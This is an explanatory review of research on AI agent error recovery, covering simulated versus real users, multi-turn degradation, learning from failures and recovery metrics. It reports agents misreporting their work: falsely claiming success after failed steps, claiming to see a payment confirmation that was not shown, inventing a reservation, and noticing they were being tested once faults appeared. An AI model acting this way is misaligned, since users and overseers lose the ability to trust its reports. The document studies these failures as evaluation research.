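To measure how much working through a user lowers agents' success rates, Barres and colleagues also let agents operate the phone themselves. GPT-4.1 completed 18 percentage points more of the tasks this way, and o4-mini 25 points more. Guiding a person may not explain the whole gap, because the agents without a user were also given a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, and could see the phone's full status, including the invalid SIM card. Both models date from April 2025.

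### Users who follow a script

BFCL's scripted user can't complain when the agent breaks something or answer when the agent asks permission to fix an error. Such a test can show whether an agent finds errors through its own checks, but not whether it responds well to a complaint or accepts a refusal.

Some live users also have little chance to complain. In 2026, the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes tested the same three agent models on the same 12 office, customer service and personal tasks (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). Singapore's software alternated between the agent and a simulated user, who could object at any turn. In Korea's version, the user was a tool that the agent called when it had a question, so a simulated customer couldn't write back unprompted to say, for example, that her phone still had no data.

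### When a model answers too early

A user may also reveal the facts of a task bit by bit, so that an answer that looked right at first turns out to be wrong. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, split into small pieces. In one instruction, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready, then adds one fact per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. Once the user reveals that snowballs melt at a rate of eight an hour, the model has to change its answer to five hours.

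GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, doing little more than choosing which fact to reveal next and rephrasing it to fit the conversation. The prompt for a similar simulated user in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) describes the user as lazy and allows at most one new fact per message. Such a user doesn't explain what is wrong with an answer, so the model being tested has to infer that the new fact changes the answer.

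Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came whole. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their whole-instruction score, so splitting the instruction lost little information. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and separated two possible causes of the drop. With S as the set of scores from those runs,

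aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could still solve many of the tasks but did so much less consistently. In the split conversations, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

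The 39% drop alone doesn't establish that, since a model might also fail because it never put the facts together. A smaller experiment on four of the six task types gives better evidence. In one version, the user repeated the facts at every turn, and in another, once at the end.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
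| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains the same facts as the single message in the second row, and the model has already had chances to answer. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own wrong answers. Letta found the same kind of harm when agents were given the history of a failed attempt.

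Few real users reveal exactly one fact per message, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became unreliable when the user spread the facts over only two messages. The models got no hint that more information was coming. A company would normally instruct its customer service agent to ask for the information it needs, which should prevent some answers given too early.

Later studies have repeated the test, but they provide little evidence about the strongest current models. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were both in the original study, kept only about 60% of their single-message performance. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, but on instructions selected because the model had often failed them, so the scores don't show how often it gets lost in general.

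Training can remove much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. Part of the training taught the model to wait to answer until it had enough information, so some of the gain probably comes from making fewer early errors, not from recovering from them more often.

### Facts that the model has but doesn't use

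A model can also go wrong after the user has told it everything it needs. Dokme and Heck studied eight open models in conversations about bookings and similar services. When a user changed a detail, such as the area for a hotel, the researchers could still identify both the old and the new value from the model's internal activity, with 87% to 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The old value also caused errors. Qwen-7B used an outdated value in 28 database searches, and blocking its access to the user's earlier statement corrected 17 of them (61%). For Llama-8B, the same step corrected 47 of 121 (39%). Blocking an unrelated part of the conversation corrected only 7% to 11%.

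In other cases, the model left one of the user's requirements out of the search. Qwen-7B did this 687 times. In 197 of those cases, its internal activity indicated that the requirement was relevant, and it didn't rate a wrong value as more likely than the right one. Dokme and Heck added just the name of the missing field, such as "area", and let the model fill in the value. This fixed 93% of the 197 cases, but only 13% of the 38 cases in which the model rated a wrong value as more likely. A short reminder from a user may therefore be enough when the agent has overlooked a fact, but not when it still relies on an old one.

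Dokme and Heck also built a program that corrects a model's searches before they run. In live conversations with a simulated user, the share of exactly correct searches rose from 32% to 62%, averaged over five models. The share of completed tasks rose only from 27% to 37%. Even nearly perfect searches would have raised completion to just 42%, so many of the failures came from other parts of the conversation.

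The program raised the share of correct searches by 16 percentage points on recorded conversations written by people, compared with 30 in conversations with a simulated user. One possible reason is that a corrected search changes the rest of a live conversation but not a recorded one. People also phrase things differently from a simulated user, though the gain persisted when a language model reworded the simulated user's messages.

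### Telling the user that a step failed

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested only what a model tells the user after a step has failed. Each of their 100 tasks consists of a user's request and a record of the failed step, in which a web page didn't load, an attachment was missing, a program crashed, the agent lacked permission, or the data was out of date. The model writes one reply. Because it can't do what the user asked, a reply claiming that it did counts as a false success.

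In 20 tasks, the request is neutral. The other 80 are divided equally among requests in which the user expects a certain answer, says the matter is urgent, demands a choice between fixed answers, or asks the model to hide the failure. Six models answered every task twice under each of three instructions. The basic instruction asked for an accurate and helpful reply. The second also banned unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the problem. The third required a form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

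| Model | Basic instruction | Ban on unsupported claims | Required form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The table shows the share of replies that falsely claimed success. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% with the basic instruction to 98.8% with the form.

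The kind of request seems to matter even more. When the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, the first three models tested (Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron and GPT-5.6 Terra) falsely claimed success in 85.0% of replies. The rate was near zero for neutral, urgent and expected-answer requests. For requests to hide the failure, it was at most 57.5%, because the average over the five equal groups was 28.5%. Some of the 85.0% may come from models following the required format too closely, since it is hard to mention a failure when the user accepts only "yes" or "no". Each kind of request also came with different tasks, so the user's pressure may not explain the whole difference.

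A single prompt of this kind gives every model the same failure and the same evidence, so if one model reports the failure and another doesn't, the difference can't be due to luck with tools. But the test can't show whether an agent would have noticed a failure that produced no message, tried another way, or withdrawn a false claim when the user questioned it. A model that always reported failure would also do well, because no task contains a step that worked. Zhu and colleagues point out that they therefore can't tell whether the form would make agents deny work they had completed.

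The tests by the two safety institutes include a kind of false report that the single prompt would miss. An agent booking a flight clicked "Pay" but didn't look at the page afterwards. It claimed to see a message confirming the payment, although the browser still showed the payment form. It then claimed to see the reservation, put two flights in the user's calendar and announced that the booking was complete. No tool had returned an error, so the agent had no known failure to disclose until it checked the page. Even agents that know about an error may not disclose it, as most models in SecondChance did not.

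### Mistakes by the simulated user

The simulated user can also make mistakes, and in about 5% of Singapore's runs it started to act as the agent. In one, the agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting and emailed the notes, and the simulated user offered to find the notes and schedule the meeting. The agent explained that it had already finished. Most of these runs returned to normal within a few turns, and Baek and colleagues saw no clear effect on the scores. The confusion can still change what an agent does. When a simulated customer asked a support agent to run diagnostic commands, the agent apologised, stopped troubleshooting and began to arrange an appointment with an engineer.

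Facts invented by the simulated user are a bigger problem for a test of recovery. In one flight task, the agent said it couldn't find the reservation and asked the user for the details. The simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the agent continued with them. The agent had reported the problem honestly, but the invented details gave it no reason to keep looking. In another run, the simulated user said it would book the flight itself, which ended the task. Baek and colleagues found that the simulated user invented things less often when they gave it more facts about the scenario and told it to keep to them.

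Barres and colleagues had people review the simulated customers in their three domains. The reviewers found user errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. In 12% of the retail conversations, the user's error made the task impossible, so even a perfect agent would have failed. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools, which limit what customers can do and give them real results to report.

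The agent's score is a poor indicator of whether the simulated user behaved properly. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores simulated users separately on the same family of tasks, found that their most common failure barely affects the agent's score. The benchmark measures only how well simulated users follow their instructions, so it doesn't show whether they resemble real people.

An agent may also realise that the user and the websites aren't real. Baek and colleagues saw this rarely, and only in the flight-booking task. One agent got an error when it entered the card details, decided that it was on a demonstration site, and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it invented a reservation and prepared to add it to the calendar. In both runs, the agent mentioned the simulation after something had failed. If failures make agents suspicious, tests that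 inject faults may be especially easy for agents to recognise as tests.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

John Smith's instructions were to show mild frustration after a failed attempt, but in the published session he only reports that there is still no signal and asks what to try next. Real customers are often less patient than that.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained polite phrases and only 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to supply more names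 and order numbers at once, so the agent had less to find out.

People made more accusations, while simulated users more often changed their approach politely. But Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions across whole conversations, not just after the agent's errors. Their results suggest that simulators make the agent's work easier, but don't show how much easier they make recovery. Making the simulator more realistic can also be hard. A prompt based on the human data made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

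Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, chosen so that the agent, GPT-4o, succeeded half the time on average with a simulated user. With the American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. It succeeded in 50.6% of sessions with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Tests with one standard simulated user would not reveal this difference.

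The agent succeeded in 30.8% of sessions with American users on the tasks it had failed in all five runs with a simulated user. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. Some of this improvement would probably have appeared in new simulated runs too, because five failures can be partly due to bad luck.

Their most useful result for recovery comes from 45 failed sessions with people and 45 with simulated users, which they examined to see who caused each failure. The user alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers misunderstand their task or do only part of what the agent asks, and the agent then has to notice and correct the mistake. A test with a more obedient customer gives the agent fewer such mistakes to correct.

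Real users may also overlook the agent's errors, in which case they won't ask the agent to fix them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the checker marked some sessions as failures, and people considered 70.6% of those successful. The checker probably rejected some good solutions, but in other sessions the customer may have left satisfied with a wrong result.

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulation, which is fast and easy to repeat. They suggest first using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with the agents to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

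### What logs of real sessions add

In both studies, people played a customer whose goal the researchers had written. Logs of real sessions show what people ask for when they choose their own goals. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of public chat logs in which slightly and severely incomplete requests were equally common. Their simulated user, who says almost nothing at first and then adds one fact at a time, is therefore an extreme case. Logs also show how much recovery depends on the user. In SWE-chat, for example, users frequently corrected the agent.

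A log rarely shows what the agent should have done, and nobody can rerun the session with a different agent and the same person. The log also misses errors the user never mentions. If the customer with two lines finds a Wi-Fi network and stops replying, the log ends with a success message, and roaming stays on for the phone at home. A phone company could find such cases by checking whether the changes to the account during the session match what the customer asked for. It could then save a checkpoint just after the error and let other agents continue the conversation from there. The customer's earlier messages would be real, but a simulated user would have to write the next one.

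## Whether agents learn from a failure

An agent that turns on roaming for the wrong line and then turns it back off has repaired its error. It has learned from the error only if it does better when the next customer with two lines writes in. Agents can repair an error without learning from it, as in the ReInBench runs where an agent repaired an error and then made another of the same type.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent can apply a lesson from a failure later only if the scaffold saves it as text and adds it to later prompts. Developers can instead train the model on the runs.

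### The same task, a similar task and a different task

The easiest test of learning is to reset the environment and give the agent the same task again. In the roaming case, the agent could pass just by remembering that this customer's second line is the one abroad. A similar task, such as helping another customer with two lines, requires the agent to have learned a rule, which is to find out which line the customer is using before changing either. An agent that only remembered the second line could now change the wrong one, because this customer may be travelling with the first. A different task, such as refunding one of two orders, requires a broader habit of confirming which record the customer means.

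In each test, the tester also needs to know how well the agent would have done without the lesson.

### Written reviews between attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced having an agent review its failures between attempts. When an attempt fails, the model reads the record and writes a short review of what went wrong and what to try instead. The environment resets, and the next attempt starts with that review in the prompt. The agent keeps at most its last three reviews.

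One test used 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. A simple rule was used to detect when an attempt had gone wrong, for example when the agent had taken more than 30 actions. An agent that wrote reviews of its failed attempts completed 130 of the tasks over 12 trials. Without the reviews, an agent reset in the same way stopped improving after six or seven trials.

In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1 and took the mug, but then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. In its review, the agent blamed the order in which it had looked for the two objects, although it had already seen the lamp when it took the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt it went straight there and finished the task. Knowing the lamp's location was enough to succeed in the same room despite the doubtful diagnosis,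 but it would not have helped in a different room.

The method did not work on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reviews of its own attempts were unhelpful.

### Learning or a lucky second try

Language models usually choose their actions with some randomness, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed even if the agent has learned nothing. If an agent has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

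P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. A tester who compared that with the 20% success rate on first attempts would see a large improvement, even if the agent remembered nothing between attempts.

The right control is an agent that starts from the same failed first attempt and gets the same number of further attempts, but no notes. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small browser tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved within six attempts.

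| Model | WebShop, plain retries | WebShop, with reviews | MiniWoB, plain retries | MiniWoB, with reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% | 82.5% | 81.2% |

Reviews helped in four of the six comparisons and hurt in two. The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is well beyond chance, but the other WebShop differences are only four to six tasks out of 100. In MiniWoB, each attempt uses a new version of the task, so a remembered fact is less useful. That may be why the gains there are smaller, although plain retries also left less room for improvement.

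Shinn and colleagues found that plain retries never led to a correct answer on a question the agent had failed in HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, plain retries raised the score from 36% to 50% over five attempts, while retries with reviews reached 49%.

Reviews changed what the agent tried. On ALFWorld, it exactly repeated its previous sequence of actions in about 11% of later attempts when it saw its reviews and 38% when it didn't. But most of the new sequences failed too. The agent recovered on 15 tasks only with reviews and on 13 only with plain retries, so a review can also make the agent stick to a wrong explanation.

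*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found a stronger version of this effect in small models that write short programs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the problems on its first attempt. With up to eight retries, each showing the failed program and the test results, it solved 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. When the retries showed only the original problem, it solved 74.9%. It also solved 68.8% when the test results were replaced with only a notice that the program was wrong, so the content of the feedback added nothing.

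The models tended to copy their failed programs, much as Gumaan's small models repeated failed tool calls. The harm from feedback had nearly disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters, and across the models tested it was smaller when first attempts were better. It may therefore be absent in current frontier models, but the control is still needed because the same feedback looks helpful when compared with a single attempt and harmful when compared with an equal number of attempts made without it.

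### Repairing failed tasks without improving on new ones

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, measured whether agents repaired their failures and whether what they learned transferred to new tasks. They used ALFWorld, WebShop, a corrected version of τ²-bench, and WebArena-Verified, which has tasks on working websites such as a shop and a forum. They tested three existing methods of saving lessons. ReasoningBank stores them as separate memories, SkillOpt edits a document of instructions, and Evo-Harness builds up guidance that the scaffold retrieves for each task.

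For each model, the researchers kept only tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agent worked through these tasks and saved lessons only from its failures. Nobody told it which runs had failed or why. To measure repair, the researchers froze the saved lessons after each update and gave the agent one more attempt at the tasks those lessons came from. To measure transfer, they ran the agent on a fixed set of other tasks from the same environment, again with the lessons frozen.

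On the WebArena sites, agents repaired between 3.5% and 15.4% of the failed tasks, but most did no better on new tasks than before they had any lessons. The table gives example results on new tasks. The WebShop figures are average scores out of 100.

| Environment | Model | Before any lessons | After all lessons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena, forum | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| WebArena, forum | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.6% | 48.1% |
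| WebArena, shop administration | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| WebShop | GLM-5.1 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The forum set has only 27 new tasks, so the drop for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a difference of two tasks. The one large gain in the table came with SkillOpt, which keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of validation tasks. That set-up had some outside feedback, although the agent never saw the scores. On ALFWorld, three models showed no lasting improvement on new tasks even after working through 800 failed ones.

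Even the modest repair rates may include some luck. Requiring three failures removes many tasks that the agent could solve on a retry, but not all. If an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task, it has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. If half of the selected tasks were like this and the rest were impossible, the agent would solve 10% of them on one more attempt without learning anything.

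The lessons transferred poorly partly because many were wrong. When people checked the lessons against the failed runs, they found a mistaken cause in 25% to 53% of updates, depending on the model, method and environment. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps searching drawers, found the statue on a shelf, left it there and ran out of steps before it found a lamp. In the lesson it saved, the agent praised the exhaustive search and recommended it for future tasks.

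Correct lessons can also fail to help an agent with new tasks. When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified, the agent got modestly better at repairing the original tasks in all five set-ups. But in four of them, it did no better on new tasks than it did without lessons. Many of the correct lessons were too closely tied to the details of the original task.

Agents that learned from successful runs improved more on new tasks than agents that learned from failures, even when the agents learning from failures saw the official verdicts or could go back and investigate. A successful run shows a complete working procedure, which an agent learning from a failed run has to guess. However, the successful runs came from easier tasks, which the model had solved in all three attempts, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the advantage.

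### Help during a run

An agent can also receive a lesson in the middle of a task, when the lesson is most likely to apply. The simplest systems that do this, such as the correction tool in *Wink*, save nothing between tasks. Meta uses that tool with its own engineers' coding agents. A second model regularly checks the session record for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the engineer's instructions, then sends the agent corrections that the engineer doesn't see.

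A judge model classified the agent as having recovered in 91% of sessions with a single correction. There was no comparison with similar uncorrected sessions, so this figure doesn't show how much the correction helped. It is also biased in the system's favour, because sessions that kept going wrong tended to receive more corrections and were counted in a separate group, where the rate was 79%.

Two other comparisons included sessions without corrections. In one, the system checked all sessions but corrected only some. It flagged a problem in 18.61% of checks in the uncorrected sessions and 15.14% in the corrected ones, so the corrections removed about a fifth of the problems. In the other, Meta turned the system on for half of its live traffic for 15 days. Tool-call failures fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These averages include many sessions that needed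 no help, so the effect on sessions that did need it was probably larger. Still, neither comparison is evidence that the corrections caused most of the 91%.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added a memory to this kind of help. The system watches the agent's last five steps. When it detects a loop or a claim the evidence doesn't support, it diagnoses the problem and gives the agent up to five lessons from similar failures. It then watches the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered.

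To measure the effect of one such intervention, the researchers continued each of 200 runs twice from the same point, once with help and once without. Agents got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of runs with help and 33.5% without it, so more than half of the recoveries with help might have happened anyway. The final score was better with help in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25.

The paired runs can't show whether the saved lessons mattered, since the agent also received a diagnosis and general advice. To find out, Ji and colleagues collected lessons on 50 tasks and tested the agent, Qwen3.5-9B, on 50 others. They used WebShop and a version of Mind2Web in which the agent can try again after a wrong action. Scores on both run from 0 to 1.

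| Help given | WebShop | Mind2Web with retries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Diagnosis and advice, no saved lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Saved lessons, shown after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| Same lessons, also visible all the time | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Lessons shown after a failure, new ones added during the test | 0.495 | 0.729 |

The difference between the second and third rows is the effect of the saved lessons and is good evidence that they transferred to new tasks. Keeping the same lessons permanently in view removed more than half of that gain on WebShop. A rule such as "broaden the search" helps an agent that keeps finding nothing, but may distract one that has already found the right product.

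This result seems to conflict with the poor transfer that Zhao and colleagues found, but the lessons were of a different kind. Sentry saves a lesson only after a repair that appears to have worked, so each lesson includes a response as well as a failure. Many also concern problems that occur in almost any task, such as repeating a search. Both of Sentry's tests used new tasks from the same benchmark, so they show transfer to similar tasks, but not that a lesson from shopping would help an agent repair a database.

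### Training on recoveries

Hu and colleagues tried training the model itself. They took failed runs from their computer-use workflows and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from points after the error, with hints about what had gone wrong. The first hint identified the step that went wrong, and later ones added the conflicting evidence and the affected data. If the model still couldn't finish the task, a teacher model tried. The researchers kept 8,577 successful continuations and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on them with the hints removed, so that it would learn to find and repair errors without being told about them.

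They then tested the model from a clean start on MyPCBench, which supplied the tasks in the workflows, and on Odysseys, a set of live web tasks from outside the training environment. The table shows the share of tasks completed in at least one of three tries.

| Training | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 24.5% | 34.9% |

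Any training on these workflows teaches the model about the applications and kinds of tasks in MyPCBench, so some of the 15.3-point gain there could have nothing to do with recovery. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a control copy of the model (the middle row) on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. It gained 4.6 points, which leaves 10.7 points that training on successful runs doesn't explain. Some of that may reflect the teacher's skill, since the teacher supplied some of the recoveries. The scores also don't show whether the trained model repaired more of its errors or made fewer of them.

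Complete recovery improved much less. When the trained model took over the original model's failed runs right after the error, it completed 4.7% of the tasks, up from 1.2% before training. When it took over 15 steps after the error, the rate rose from zero to 1.8%, and at 20 and 25 steps it stayed at zero. At 25 steps, the trained model noticed 29.0% of the errors, up from 15.6%, but it still couldn't repair the damage and finish the task.

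## How recovery is scored, and why published rates disagree

Headline figures for recovery range from 11% to 55%. The table lists one from each of the five main studies and the choices that affected it.

| Study | Headline rate | Who made the error | Was it visible? | Was the agent warned? | What counted as recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duan and colleagues (ReInBench) | 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks | The agent, in the same run | Varied | No | Getting past the error, even if the task failed |
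| Sah and colleagues (UndoBench) | 46.7% of faulted runs | Nobody, since the tester injected a fault | Yes, as a failed call | Only by the error message | Finishing a task that the agent could do without the fault |
| Hu and colleagues (CUA-Recovery) | At most 25.5% of tasks | The agent, in an earlier failed run | Usually not for many steps | No | Finishing the whole task in at least one of three tries |
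| Dokme and colleagues (SecondChance) | 16% of errors, for the best model without help | Other models | Usually not | No | Correcting the error, harming nothing else, meeting the user's goal and disclosing the error |
| Letta (Recovery-Bench) | 11.2% of tasks | A weaker model | Varied | Not told which step had failed | Finishing the task |

The 46.7% rate comes from two small Llama models and the 16% rate from GPT-6.1-sol, a far stronger model, but the tests differed too much to rank the agents by these rates. The Llama models received an error message, had no mistake of their own to find, and were scored only on tasks they could otherwise do. GPT-6.1-sol usually had to find an error without the help of a message, and after fixing it could still fail on any of several other conditions.

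ReInBench has the highest recovery rate, partly because an agent only had to get past the error to count as recovered, and partly because it used ordinary runs, which contain many mistakes that are easy to fix. Hu et al. and Letta started from runs that had already failed, so their samples leave out most of the errors that agents repair.

The same runs can score very differently depending on how success is defined. Hu and colleagues measured task completion but also gave partial credit, using a weighted list of criteria for each task. When Claude Opus 4.8 took over right after its error, it completed none of the tasks but earned 35.3% of the credit. When GPT-5.5 took over 20 steps after its error, it completed 25.5% of the tasks and earned 68.5% of the credit. The judge scored the whole run, so some of that credit may be for work done before the takeover.

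### The choice of denominator

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 20 of which nobody could undo. It tries to repair 40 of the others, succeeds with 30, and then finishes the task in 18 of those cases. It has repaired 30% of all its errors, 37.5% of the fixable ones and 75% of those it tried to repair. If recovery also requires finishing the task, it has recovered from 18% of all its errors.

Published rates use all of these denominators. Bin and colleagues divided by attempted repairs, while Dokme and colleagues divided by all errors, fixable or not. GPT-6.1-sol's 16% recovery rate comes from 12 complete recoveries out of 75 errors. Only 37 of those errors had a known fix, so counting only those 37 would give a rate of up to 32%.

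For users, the recovery rate should be calculated over all errors, because damage that can't be undone still affects them. To compare how well two agents repair errors, it makes more sense to count only fixable errors, and to use the same ones for both agents. The share of attempted repairs that succeed is useful mainly for finding out why an agent fails.

A recovery rate also depends on whether researchers average over errors or over runs. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in one run and repairs nine, then makes one error in each of nine other runs and repairs none. It has repaired 9 of 19 errors, or 47%. If each run counts equally, its average recovery rate is 9%. Duan and colleagues averaged over errors, so a single run full of small corrected slips can noticeably raise an agent's rate.

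### One success in three tries, or three in three

Hu and colleagues counted a task as completed if any of three tries succeeded, while Dokme and colleagues measured their 16% with one try per error. The 25.5% in the table could therefore correspond to a single-try rate anywhere from 8.5%, if each completed task succeeded on only one try, to 25.5%, if each succeeded on all three.

A stricter measure counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in every run. If runs are independent and the agent succeeds in each with probability p, it succeeds in all k runs with probability pᵏ. A benchmark reports the average of this probability over its tasks.

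In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured both. They wrote 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner, based on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. They ran 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each, or 53,100 runs in total. The average success rate was 44.4% for a single run, 61.2% for at least one success in three runs, and 28.2% for success in all three.

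For GPT-6 Astra, the best model, the three rates were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%. If it had the same 62.5% chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 94.7% of them and all three times on only 24.4%. The actual rates are much closer together because it passes some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Still, its result changed between attempts on about a quarter of the tasks, so a single run per task doesn't reliably show which errors an agent can repair.

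Success in any of three runs is a reasonable measure when someone can check the results and discard the bad ones, as a developer can with code. Success in all three is a better measure for an agent working on a customer's account, where the damage from a failed repair remains.

### Whether the task could still be completed

Even an agent that is good at recovery can't complete a task once the goal is out of reach. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how often failed runs reach that point. They cut each run off after each step in turn, applied the actions from the task's reference solution, and checked whether these still produced the right result. The table's last column gives the share of failed runs in which, by this test, some step put the goal out of reach.

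| Tasks | Agent | Failed runs | Goal put out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, retail | Llama 3.1 8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |
| τ-bench, airline | Llama 3.1 8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |

Some of the failed telecom runs counted in the 87.4% may still have been recoverable, because the test applies only the reference actions and never tries to undo anything. For example, if an agent had turned on roaming for the wrong line, the reference solution would turn it on for the right one and leave the mistake in place. The test would probably count the goal as out of reach, although one more tool call would fix the mistake.

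The coding figure is also uncertain because it rises from 7.6% to 52.4% if the test is only whether the reference patch can still be applied to the code. Elsewhere in the same paper, Naagarajan and Streif identify a step that put the goal out of reach in 120 of the 198 runs, which would make the figure 61%.

The figure for τ-bench retail is low because in nearly all of those failures the agent did nothing that blocked the goal. It stopped before finishing, often by handing the customer to a person. Such a run has no wrong action to undo, so a study that assigns an error to every failed run has to choose a step by convention. Naagarajan and Streif chose the point where the agent gave up. As a result, a rule that always picks the last step is right for 96% of a smaller set of retail failures. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, rules based only on position did about as well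 as random guessing (44% against 43%). A method for locating errors should therefore have to beat such rules before anyone concludes that it uses the content of the run.

### Checkers that pass damage or reject good work

Checkers that test only whether the agent reached the goal can miss damage along the way, as the τ²-bench telecom tasks showed. ShellBench has separate criteria for correctness and safety, so its results give an idea of how common this is. In one task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not reveal the entry in its reply. Of 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion.

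Not all of those failures were harmful. One of the most commonly failed safety criteria requires a plan to include a child's school pickup, so an answer that leaves it out fails. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that criteria like this partly measure whether an answer is complete.

Strict checkers produce the opposite error. In the dinner task, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152. In 331 attempts, the agent failed only because it hadn't named the files that supported its choice. Those attempts scored zero, the same as recommending a restaurant that was closed. A recovery test with a similar requirement could fail an agent that repaired its error perfectly but left something out of its report.

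### What a judge can see

A language-model judge's verdict depends on the evidence researchers give it. MyPCBench, the source of the tasks in CUA-Recovery, originally relied on screenshots. Strong agents often use the command line, which leaves few screenshots, so the judge may miss completed work. When Hu and colleagues also gave their judge the terminal output, tool results and a log of the agent's actions, GPT-5.5's score rose from the official 45.1% to 85.0%.

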